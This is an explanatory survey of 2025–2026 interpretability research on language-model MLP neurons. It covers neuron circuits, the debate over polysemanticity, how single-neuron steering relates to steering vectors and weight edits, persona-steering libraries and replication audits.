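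They also compared how small changes in the input affect the output of the transcoder and of the original MLP. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone. All the other features together scored about 0.05. These other features may still describe something real, but they contributed little to this score.

### Small circuits of neurons

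Before this comparison, Arora and colleagues had tested directly whether neurons were worse units than sparse autoencoder features. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that can reproduce a behaviour while all other units are held at their average activations. They counted each unit separately at each token position.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the verb that follows must agree with "athlete", not "managers". For each of four sentence patterns, they had 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, plus 40 other pairs for testing. They measured the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms.

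A circuit's faithfulness is the share of this difference that survives when everything outside the circuit is set to its average:

> faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (whole model − nothing)

Faithfulness is the share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, measured from a baseline with every unit set to its average. If the logit difference is 5 in the whole model, 1 at the baseline and 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.8 - 1) / (5 - 1), or 95%. The researchers also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. If the circuit is good, this should remove nearly all of the behaviour.

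They could not test every possible set of units, so they ranked the units by estimated influence. The established method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between one sentence and its pair. They replaced it with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP treats attention weights, the divisors in normalisation and part of each neuron's gate as constants, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. It then multiplies each unit's change in activation by the resulting gradient. The final tests all used the unmodified model.

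With this ranking, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, each of which acts at every token. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about the same size as the neuron circuits. Earlier studies had favoured autoencoders partly because they compared autoencoder features with coordinates of the MLP's output, which needed circuits about 100 times larger than neurons did, and partly because they ranked neurons with integrated gradients, which was less accurate.

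A list of 200 neurons is still far from an explanation. When Arora and colleagues also traced the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily.

Their case study gives an example of a readable part of a circuit. They asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to its capital. The researchers found 257 influential neurons with their method and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful. These neurons fell into six groups, for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Anthropic had earlier used a form of transcoder to find the same six groups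 in another model.

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Doing this to any group except the one for states changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state.

One neuron in layer 23 had the most influence in the "say a capital" group. Its automatic description linked it to the word "is" when referring to state capitals. Changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of 50 similar questions. For Dallas, that means answering "Texas" instead of "Austin".

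This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent role in one kind of question. It is weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers selected 23 out of 257 neurons for having descriptions that made sense. Some of those descriptions were still only approximate. One neuron in the Dallas group responded mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group was described as responding to words ending in "un".

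### Outlier residual coordinates

The MLP outputs that needed much larger circuits are vectors in residual coordinates, which suggests that single residual coordinates are poor units of explanation. A few outlier coordinates still attract attention because of their extreme values, but those values appear to be a by-product of the training algorithm.

An outlier can nevertheless seem vital in an ablation test. Suppose 4,095 entries of a residual stream have a typical size of 1 and the last entry is 200. Normalisation divides every entry by the stream's root mean square, which is 3.28. If an experimenter sets the outlier to zero, the divisor falls to 1, and the next layer receives every other entry at more than three times its usual size. The model may then fail badly, but this would not show that the outlier represents a concept. Mean ablation avoids the problem if the outlier is almost the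 same on every input, because it then leaves the outlier nearly unchanged.

Outliers also distort comparisons between activations. Two streams that share this value of 200 have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 even if their other 4,095 entries are unrelated. Researchers who find two similar activations should therefore check that the similarity doesn't come from a few coordinates.

### The claims in the dispute of late 2026

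In October 2026, Cammarata argued in a widely read essay that researchers had misread the evidence for polysemanticity and superposition, and that networks are already built from understandable parts. Tigges and colleagues published the companion paper in November. Two weeks later, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). Others soon challenged parts of the argument.

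The debate involves four separate claims:

- Only a small share of neurons matters for any one token.
- Most neurons have a single purpose.
- A short description can predict when a neuron is active.
- Neurons are sufficient to explain what a model does.

Evidence for one claim may provide little support for the others. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts would still have two purposes even if it were inactive on nearly all images and "cat faces and car fronts" predicted its activations perfectly.

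### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. An additional shared expert processes every token. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer, set the other 92.2% to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%.

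inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, recalculated this figure and extended the test to 23 open models. When the shared expert's neurons are included, the original procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with the 7.8% that the headline figure implies. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and 12% are then enough to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss.

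The researchers held the rise in loss at 2.9% in every model and measured how many neurons each one needed. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose with model size in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
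|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The extra layers explain only part of the increase. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and the smallest has 18, but the number needed in each layer also rises about sixfold.

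These results don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one purpose, since a larger model may use more pieces of information at each token. But they show that a low percentage can be a misleading measure of how easy a model is to understand. Explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model from all the neurons it needs would mean considering 286,000 neurons.

The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement don't contradict these figures, because the tests were different. Their circuit only had to preserve the model's choice between two forms of a verb, and the other neurons were held at their averages. The later tests set the other neurons to zero and required the remaining ones to preserve the model's predictions of text in general.

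A 2.9% rise in loss may also reflect serious damage. If the loss was 2 before the ablation, it rises by 0.058. The model could be giving each correct token about 6% less probability than before, for example 47% instead of 50%. But the average would be the same if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the correct token became about 330 times less likely in the remaining 1%. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, suggested that GPT-4 might still predict most common tokens roughly correctly after losing 95% of its circuits, whereas losing the same share would visibly damage GPT-2. A fixed rise in loss may therefore represent more internal damage in a larger model, in which case it would lead to underestimates of the share of neurons that large models need.

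### Whether a neuron has one purpose

Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what a person regards as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines.

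He attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one input may start responding to a related one, and then to another related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, a network could combine almost any concepts in one neuron if they rarely occur together.

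Cammarata also reinterprets the evidence from image models. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published an example of a car feature that appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained InceptionV1, the image model in those early studies, with more recent architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% of those in the new version were. This suggests that some of the early polysemanticity came from a badly designed network, but it doesn't show how much superposition there is in language models, which have to represent far more concepts.

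Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's purpose by what it does in the model. They trace which earlier neurons activate it and how later neurons use its output, then group these patterns into modes. Most neurons in their study have one mode, or one that accounts for most of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

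Shone and Dunlap focus on what neurons add to the residual stream. They read each neuron's contribution with the J-lens, which translates a vector into the tokens it tends to promote later. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, and its automatic description does not mention the name, but its output makes sense for both questions. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

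This result depends on looking at the output. A neuron always writes a multiple of the same vector, so some consistency is guaranteed. The result is still informative because the write vector could have been a mixture of unrelated concepts, as we would expect from superposition. But whether the John neuron has one purpose or two depends on whether we take its purpose to be promoting a name or recognising a person. The J-lens also covers only single-token concepts, so it could miss a different kind of mixture.

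Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they tested partly by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. Earlier studies had suggested that a model represents the same concept differently from one layer to the next, so the same write vector might mean one thing at layer 10 and another at layer 25. If Shone and Dunlap are right, researchers can compare neurons in different layers by their write vectors, without a separate translation for each layer.

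Much of the disagreement with the older view may be due to activation strength. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how well a judge could distinguish texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the researchers sampled from the whole range. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence through strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Weaker activations may therefore matter less, but they still have some effect on the model's predictions, and their meaning is less clear.

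Whether a neuron has a clear meaning also depends on the model's size and architecture. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) examined neurons that recur in independently trained models. Larger models had more of these neurons, and the neurons were more selective, but they made up a smaller fraction of all neurons. The most interpretable neurons may therefore become clearer with scale but still not represent the rest.

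In mixture-of-experts models, the router may make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only words about cooking, its neurons will respond only to those words, even if they would have responded to others. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and neurons looked almost as selective. The researchers have not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They plan a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

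### Whether a description predicts a neuron's activations

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to experiment on neurons and describe them, then tested the descriptions. A judge given only a neuron's description could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. Models could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

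The third test was simulation, in which a model predicts the neuron's activation at each token from the description. Ablating a neuron makes the language model's predictions worse, and the test measures how much of this damage the simulated activations repair. For the neuron's strong activations, they repaired 73% of what the best achievable simulation could. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best achievable simulation could remove 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean removing about 0.006.

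These results are far better than those of 2023, although the methods and models are too different for a direct comparison. Simulation is the most demanding of the three tests. The 95% score on detection is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random passage usually has nothing to do with the neuron. A description such as "US states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. The judge would need passages about other states, such as Utah, to tell which description is right.

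Every such result also depends on the texts that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability should help people anticipate unexpected behaviour, so its descriptions have to work on unusual inputs. The post proposes tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

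Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. This could happen with the John neuron, because a dataset about computer security and one about religion would suggest different descriptions of its inputs.

### Whether neurons are enough to explain behaviour

Even if a neuron has a clear purpose, much of a model's behaviour may remain unexplained, because some concepts may exist only in combinations of neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the neuron and the transcoder feature that best separated texts with the phrase from texts without it. The selected neurons' average score on this task was 0.988 out of 1. But when the researchers checked the text that activated each unit most strongly, the transcoder feature was responding to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron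 in almost none. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

The neurons therefore carried enough information to detect the phrases without being dedicated to them. Linear probes have a similar limitation, because they can decode information that the model does not use. It is also unclear whether the transcoder found phrases that the model itself represents or learned its own detectors for phrases that are common in text.

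In another example, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 activated, none of them specific to the colour. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons did respond specifically to red. The activations that a neuron shared with one of these features formed a cluster separate from its unrelated activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that some polysemanticity is real and that transcoders can resolve it.

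The researchers also tested how well a few strong neurons could replace a whole MLP. The selected neurons did badly on their own. With a single trained linear correction to their combined output, they kept the model's predictions closer to the original predictions than a transcoder did. The transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, so some of what it reconstructs seems to have little effect on predictions.

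Even a researcher who knew what each unit means might not know which units affect each other. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic maintain that neurons are polysemantic, but they identify a problem that would remain even if each unit had a single meaning. All units communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are units. If w is one neuron's write vector and g is a later neuron's gate vector, the strength of their direct connection is g·w. With so few dimensions, most of these dot products cannot be zero. Some pairs will appear strongly connected although they are never active on the same text, and others will interfere with each other in ways that don't help the model. A researcher who reads only the weights cannot easily separate these connections from the useful ones.

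Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how clear neurons and overlapping directions could exist in the same model. She expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. The stream needs compression much more because it carries information between all the layers. If the neurons used superposition too, she argues, the combined interference would cause too much noise, and correcting it would probably not be worthwhile. She also notes that one method of breaking down a model's weights finds fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas superposition among the neurons should produce more.

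## Steering with single neurons and with directions compared

If a neuron has a clear function, researchers could steer a model by changing that neuron instead of constructing a steering vector. By late October 2026, several people had published demonstrations in which changing one neuron gave a small Qwen model a new personality. Most such demonstrations are ordinary steering along a direction already present in the model's weights.

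### Pushing a neuron by a constant amount

An MLP neuron with activation a and write vector w adds a w to the residual stream. If an experimenter raises the activation by a fixed amount c, the neuron adds

> (a + c) w = a w + c w

The stream gains c w on top of what the neuron would have added anyway. This is the usual steering formula, h′ = h + s v, with w as the steering vector and c as the strength. The match is exact in most models, because nothing nonlinear happens between the activation and the stream. (Gemma models are an exception, since they normalise the MLP's output before adding it.)

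Some write vectors are longer than others, so the same c would push some neurons' outputs much harder. Experimenters correct for this by choosing a dose, which is the length of the added vector as a fraction of r, the typical length of the residual stream at that layer:

> c = dose × r / |w|

If r is 20, the write vector has length 0.5 and the dose is 0.3, then c = 0.3 × 20 / 0.5 = 12. Raising the activation by 12 adds a vector of length 12 × 0.5 = 6, which is 30% of r. For a neuron whose write vector has length 2, c would be 3, but the added vector would still have length 6. So at a given dose, the vectors added by two neurons in the same layer differ only in direction.

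The neuron's gate and up vectors determine when it is naturally active, but they don't appear in either formula because a constant push is the same whether or not the neuron would be active. A description of the texts that activate a neuron therefore doesn't predict what pushing it will do, and the result of a push is evidence about w, not about what the neuron normally does.

Adding a constant to a neuron's activation can also take it far outside its natural range. If the activation in the example never exceeds 3 in ordinary text, raising it by 12 adds four times the neuron's largest natural contribution at every token. In ordinary text, by contrast, the strong activations that Tigges and colleagues found most influential are rare.

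### Adding to an activation and scaling it

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The neuron always steers along the same direction, w, but its reading vectors set the strength at each token. An experimenter can preserve this gating by multiplying the activation a by a constant k. This adds (k − 1) a w to the stream, so it has no effect where the neuron is inactive.

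The table shows how much three interventions change the activation of the same neuron at three tokens.

| Natural activation | Raise by 2 | Multiply by 3 | Set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +2 | +3 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| −1.5 | +2 | −3 | +3.5 |

In the last row, raising the activation and multiplying it push the stream in opposite directions. The same should happen with the Llama neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author. Shone and Dunlap noted in their companion post that this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding −w. Multiplying its activation by 3 on the Gospel question should promote "John" more strongly, while raising the activation by a constant should suppress the name.

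Multiplying is therefore the better test of what a neuron does in the model, while adding works better for introducing a concept that the context doesn't already call for. Arora and colleagues multiplied activations to test their "say a capital" neurons, whereas the personality demonstrations use addition.

### A learned direction as a mixture of write vectors

A steering vector computed from examples, or trained, will rarely coincide with one neuron's write vector. If the 12,288 write vectors in a layer of Qwen3-8B pointed in random directions, the one closest to any chosen direction in the 4,096-dimensional stream would still be about 86° away from it. Training makes write vectors less random than that, but a learned direction normally has to be a mixture:

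> v = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Different lists of amounts c can produce the same steering vector. For example, three neurons might write to a stream with two entries, with write vectors w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (1, 1). The steering vector (2, 2) can then be written as 2w₁ + 2w₂, as 2w₃, or as w₁ + w₂ + w₃. Raising the first two activations by 1 and lowering the third by 1 leaves the stream unchanged, so adding any multiple of that change to one list gives another list that produces the same vector.

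In each layer of Qwen3-8B, at least 12,288 − 4,096 = 8,192 independent combinations of activation changes add nothing to the residual stream. (Makelov and colleagues' misleading patches in GPT-2 relied on combinations of this kind.) A researcher therefore needs an additional criterion to identify "the neurons that make up" a steering vector, and the answer depends on the criterion. In the toy example, using the fewest neurons selects only w₃, while minimizing the sum of squared changes selects all three neurons, in amounts of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3.

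For a difference of means, the model's own activations supply a natural choice. The stream is a sum of everything written to it, so the difference between two groups' average streams is a sum of differences:

> v = Δ(embeddings) + Δ(attention heads) + Δa₁w₁ + Δa₂w₂ + …

Here Δa is the difference in a neuron's average activation between the groups. An experimenter can measure every term, so this list is unique. For a vector taken after the 18th layer of Qwen3-8B, it includes terms from 221,184 neurons, plus the attention heads' contributions. A vector trained by gradient descent has no such list, because no run of the model produced it.

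A mixture also has a practical advantage when two neurons each write some of the intended concept along with a different unwanted component, because combining them can cancel the unwanted components. Steering with one neuron adds its whole write vector, including the unwanted component.

### Weight edits that amount to steering

Changing weights and changing activations look like separate ways to control a model, but some weight edits are steering in another form. Suppose someone edits a layer by adding b₁d to the first neuron's write vector, b₂d to the second's, and so on, where d is one fixed direction. If m is the MLP's original output, the new output is

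> m′ = m + (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) d

At every token, the edit adds a multiple of d to the stream, and that multiple depends linearly on the current activations. Setting each b to −(d·w) removes d from everything the MLP writes. The formula then becomes m′ = m − (d·m) d, which is the same operation as removing a direction from an activation.

For instance, let d = (1, 0), and let two neurons have the write vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.2, 1). Erasing d changes them to (0, 0.8) and (0, 1). At a token where only the first neuron is active, with activation 5, the edit pushes the stream by −3 along d. If only the second is active, also at 5, the push is +1, and if neither is active there is no push. The four kinds of intervention compare as follows:

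| Intervention | Added to the stream | Varies with context |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one neuron's activation by c | c w | No |
| Multiply one neuron's activation by k | (k − 1) a w | Yes |
| Add a steering vector | s v | No |
| Edit write vectors along d | (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) d | Yes |

A much-discussed edit from November 2026 belongs in the last row. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without gradient training. The small Qwen model often gets stuck repeating itself while it reasons. Astra edited 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on the MATH-500 benchmark, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports that the share of MATH-500 answers that ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens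 fell from 93% to 33%.

Takehi and colleagues presented this as an example of language models "natively" reading and writing weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit is equivalent to context-dependent steering. Astra first looked at Qwen's answers and confirmed that looping was the main problem, a possibility its instructions had mentioned. It then wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, built a direction for looping from them, chose where to intervene, and applied the direction to the MLP output weights there. Apart from the last step, this is how a researcher would usually build a steering vector.

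This equivalence led to a better edit, in which Wang and colleagues kept Astra's direction but trained a "sensing vector" that sets how hard to push along it, based on the current activations. The edit resembles an MLP neuron without the nonlinearity, because one vector reads the activations and another is added in proportion to the result. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real answers did.

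In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objects to how the original post grouped its experiments. In some of them, Astra worked from the raw numbers alone, but only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. He describes the result as work a human engineer could do, but notes that AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed at it.

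The gain in accuracy is also weak evidence of better mathematical ability. As Maier explains, the edit removed an obstacle, and the same approach barely helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops (its score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%). There was only one run for each budget of model evaluations, and the results were uneven. With 25 batches instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%. The original post did not compare the edit with other sampling settings or with ordinary removal of a direction, so it can't show that editing weights has an advantage over steering.

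### Units that detect a concept and units that produce it

Steering towards a concept with a unit that is active when the concept appears often fails. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) showed why, using sparse autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models. It gave each feature one score for detecting a concept and another for producing it.

Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's writing direction. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers strongly activated the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and recorded the best-ranked token from the list. They then calculated

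> (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

and subtracted the value without the intervention. For a token near the top of the ranking, the first factor is almost 1, so the score is close to the gain in probability.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third of the layers. Both scores were low in the layers between.

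One detector, a feature from layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect on the text. At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over. The direction evidently represents the word the model has just read, and later layers use it to predict what usually follows. A feature from layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its top tokens were forms of "hair", and steering with it at the right strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

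When Arad and colleagues discarded features with output scores below 0.9, the average number of listed tokens per continuation rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. This test is slightly circular, since the same list of tokens defines the output score. AxBench, with its judging model, is more independent. These are the scores, out of 2, for the larger Gemma 2 model:

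| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Wu and colleagues' trained vector | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench result. The filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31 compared with unfiltered features in the researchers' own runs, so other differences in the set-up account for much of the rest. The filter only discards weak features and doesn't improve them, so it doesn't help someone who needs one of the discarded concepts. Still, selecting features by their effect on the output made an unsupervised method competitive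 with a trained one.

An MLP neuron detects patterns in its input with g and u and writes its output with w. If a neuron reads "primary" and writes "school", increasing its activation would promote "school" rather than "primary". Training can also change whether a detector affects behaviour. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, found that neurons which distinguish harmful from harmless requests influence refusal in chat models, whereas similar neurons in the corresponding base models affect only the content of the text.

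### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

Joshua Fonseca Rivera's *Neuron Persona Library* is the largest collection of single-neuron pushes. Every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B was pushed up in one run and down in another while the model answered "Who are you?" Without a push, the model says it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 runs, or 3.9%, it said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7 made it say it was a smallpox virus. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic.

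Each push started at a dose of 1.25, which makes the added vector longer than the stream. If the reply was incoherent, the push was retried at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and the strongest coherent reply was kept. Each push took slightly more than two attempts on average, so incoherent replies were common. The next table shows what these doses do to a stream of typical length when the write vector is at right angles to it. It also includes the dose of 0.3 from the earlier example for comparison.

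| Dose | Length of the stream afterwards | Rotation away from its original direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.04 times | 17° |
| 0.5 | 1.12 times | 27° |
| 1.0 | 1.41 times | 45° |
| 1.25 | 1.60 times | 51° |

At the highest dose, the residual stream is closer to the neuron's write vector than to the model's own activation, so later layers receive mainly a vector the experimenter supplied.

Replies under such strong pushes are also unstable. About a third changed when the software batched the same prompt with different ones, which alters the arithmetic only by rounding error. The clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reproduced in three different batch layouts. Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned all the labels, and no person has checked them.

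The library shows that thousands of write vectors can change how this model describes itself. It can't show that neurons are special in this respect, because it doesn't compare them with random directions of the same length. If random directions also produced personas 4% of the time, the personas would reflect how the model responds to large disturbances in general. A persona also doesn't reveal what the neuron normally does, since it comes from a single question and a steering strength the neuron may never reach on its own.

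Breen, in *Talkie Persona Library*, repeated the experiment with Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. He began with 400 randomly chosen neurons, then searched promising layers more closely. Talkie often answers "Who are you?" as a historical person even without steering, so Breen ran unsteered controls with each batch and warns that a count of personas doesn't measure the effect of a push. He treats a surprising reply as a lead for further study, and notes that strong pushes can take activations outside their natural range.

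### Audits of the demonstrations

The most widely shared examples had usually been selected more heavily than those in either library. At a persona rate of 3.9%, someone who pushes 100 random neurons can expect about four striking replies and can publish the best one. Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* has an interactive map of how 14 neurons change Qwen3.5-4B's answers about which country owns a region. Benson states on the page that he chose the prompts to make each neuron's influence visible. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but it doesn't show how often the neurons would change answers to other prompts.

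Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, cite three replication reports from the last week of October 2026 and summarise them as showing that many published single-neuron recipes are fragile or nonspecific. The recipes' effects varied with the dose, the test setting, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. N. Watson wrote two of the reports, *Persona neurons, pushed hard* and *What steering demos measure*, and M. Bowling wrote the third, *I audited the viral Qwen neuron zoo*. One of Watson's reports also supports the point that a steered effect need not fit a single label.

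Sensitivity to quantization is consistent with the batch results from Qwen3-8B. If a strong push leaves the model close to switching between two replies, a small numerical change can determine which one it gives. The effect could also be nonspecific, meaning that many pushes of the same length would do much the same thing. Ruling that out requires pushing other neurons in the same layer at the same dose.

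### A neuron for emotional distance

Chawla and Dhiman's study, published in November, included this control. "Single-coordinate" in its title refers to one MLP neuron's activation, not to a residual coordinate. They wanted a chatbot character who behaves like a "distant crush", guarded but sometimes warm, and looked for one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B that could steer this behavior.

They first tried to change how a character treats someone by using four neurons from Neuronary, a public catalogue of single-neuron recipes. Steering with "Partner" inserted words such as "partner", and "Sleepy" brought in sleep. With "Second Guesser", the model repeated the prompt or dropped the character, and with "Secret obsession" it produced repetitive nonsense. None of these neurons had been advertised for changing how a character treats someone, so the failures don't refute the original demonstrations. The results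 suggest that some of the labels name a topic the neuron's output promotes, and that such a neuron may not be useful for this kind of change.

To find their own candidate, Chawla and Dhiman wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. To "Can we meet again soon?", for example, the guarded character says maybe next week and the eager one suggests tomorrow. They ran the model on all 16 replies and scored each neuron by

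> score = (|w| / r) × (average activation on guarded replies − average activation on eager replies)

The score's absolute value is the length of the neuron's term, Δa w, in the difference of means, relative to the length of the residual stream vector. The method therefore takes the usual contrast and keeps only one neuron's contribution to it. An earlier version that contrasted guarded replies with typical assistant replies found neurons that had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk.

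The search found neuron 7515 in layer 9 (L9N7515). At a dose of 0.6 the character coldly refused invitations, and at −0.6 it became effusive. At 0.3 it declined but proposed an alternative, which was closer to the intended style. In the final test, the character answered nine new messages three times each. Three language models rated the replies for distance from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (keeping the other person at arm's length). The models were not told which intervention had produced each reply.

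| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons in layer 9, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| L9N7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| L9N7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

The three random neurons also made the character more distant, producing between 6% and 48% of the rise that L9N7515 produced at the same dose, depending on the neuron and the rater. Without this control, a reader would have credited the whole rise to the choice of L9N7515. Three neurons are a small sample, but L9N7515 scored well above each of them with every rater, and the test used different messages from the ones Chawla and Dhiman had used to find it.

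They also switched the sign of the push between messages to make the character alternate between warm and cool. Across 24 planned switches, the raters judged that the character's distance moved in the planned direction 18 to 21 times and the opposite way once or twice. With a random neuron on the same schedule, it moved as planned 7 to 9 times and the opposite way 7 to 12 times. Most of the contrast came from the cool turns, which had average ratings of 3.05 to 3.43. Warm turns scored about the same as no steering, probably because the unsteered character was already so eager that it could hardly become warmer.

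Steering lowered coherence ratings from about 4.9 to between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5. One of the nine messages asked for 9 times 6, which the unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials. At a dose of 0.3, it gave the answer once, and in some trials it replied "Who cares about math" instead. It never gave a wrong number, so the push made it answer less often without impairing its arithmetic. At 0.5, distance stopped rising and the replies became vaguer. The weakest push in the Qwen3-8B library also has a nominal dose of 0.5, although the two studies used different models and measured r on different texts.

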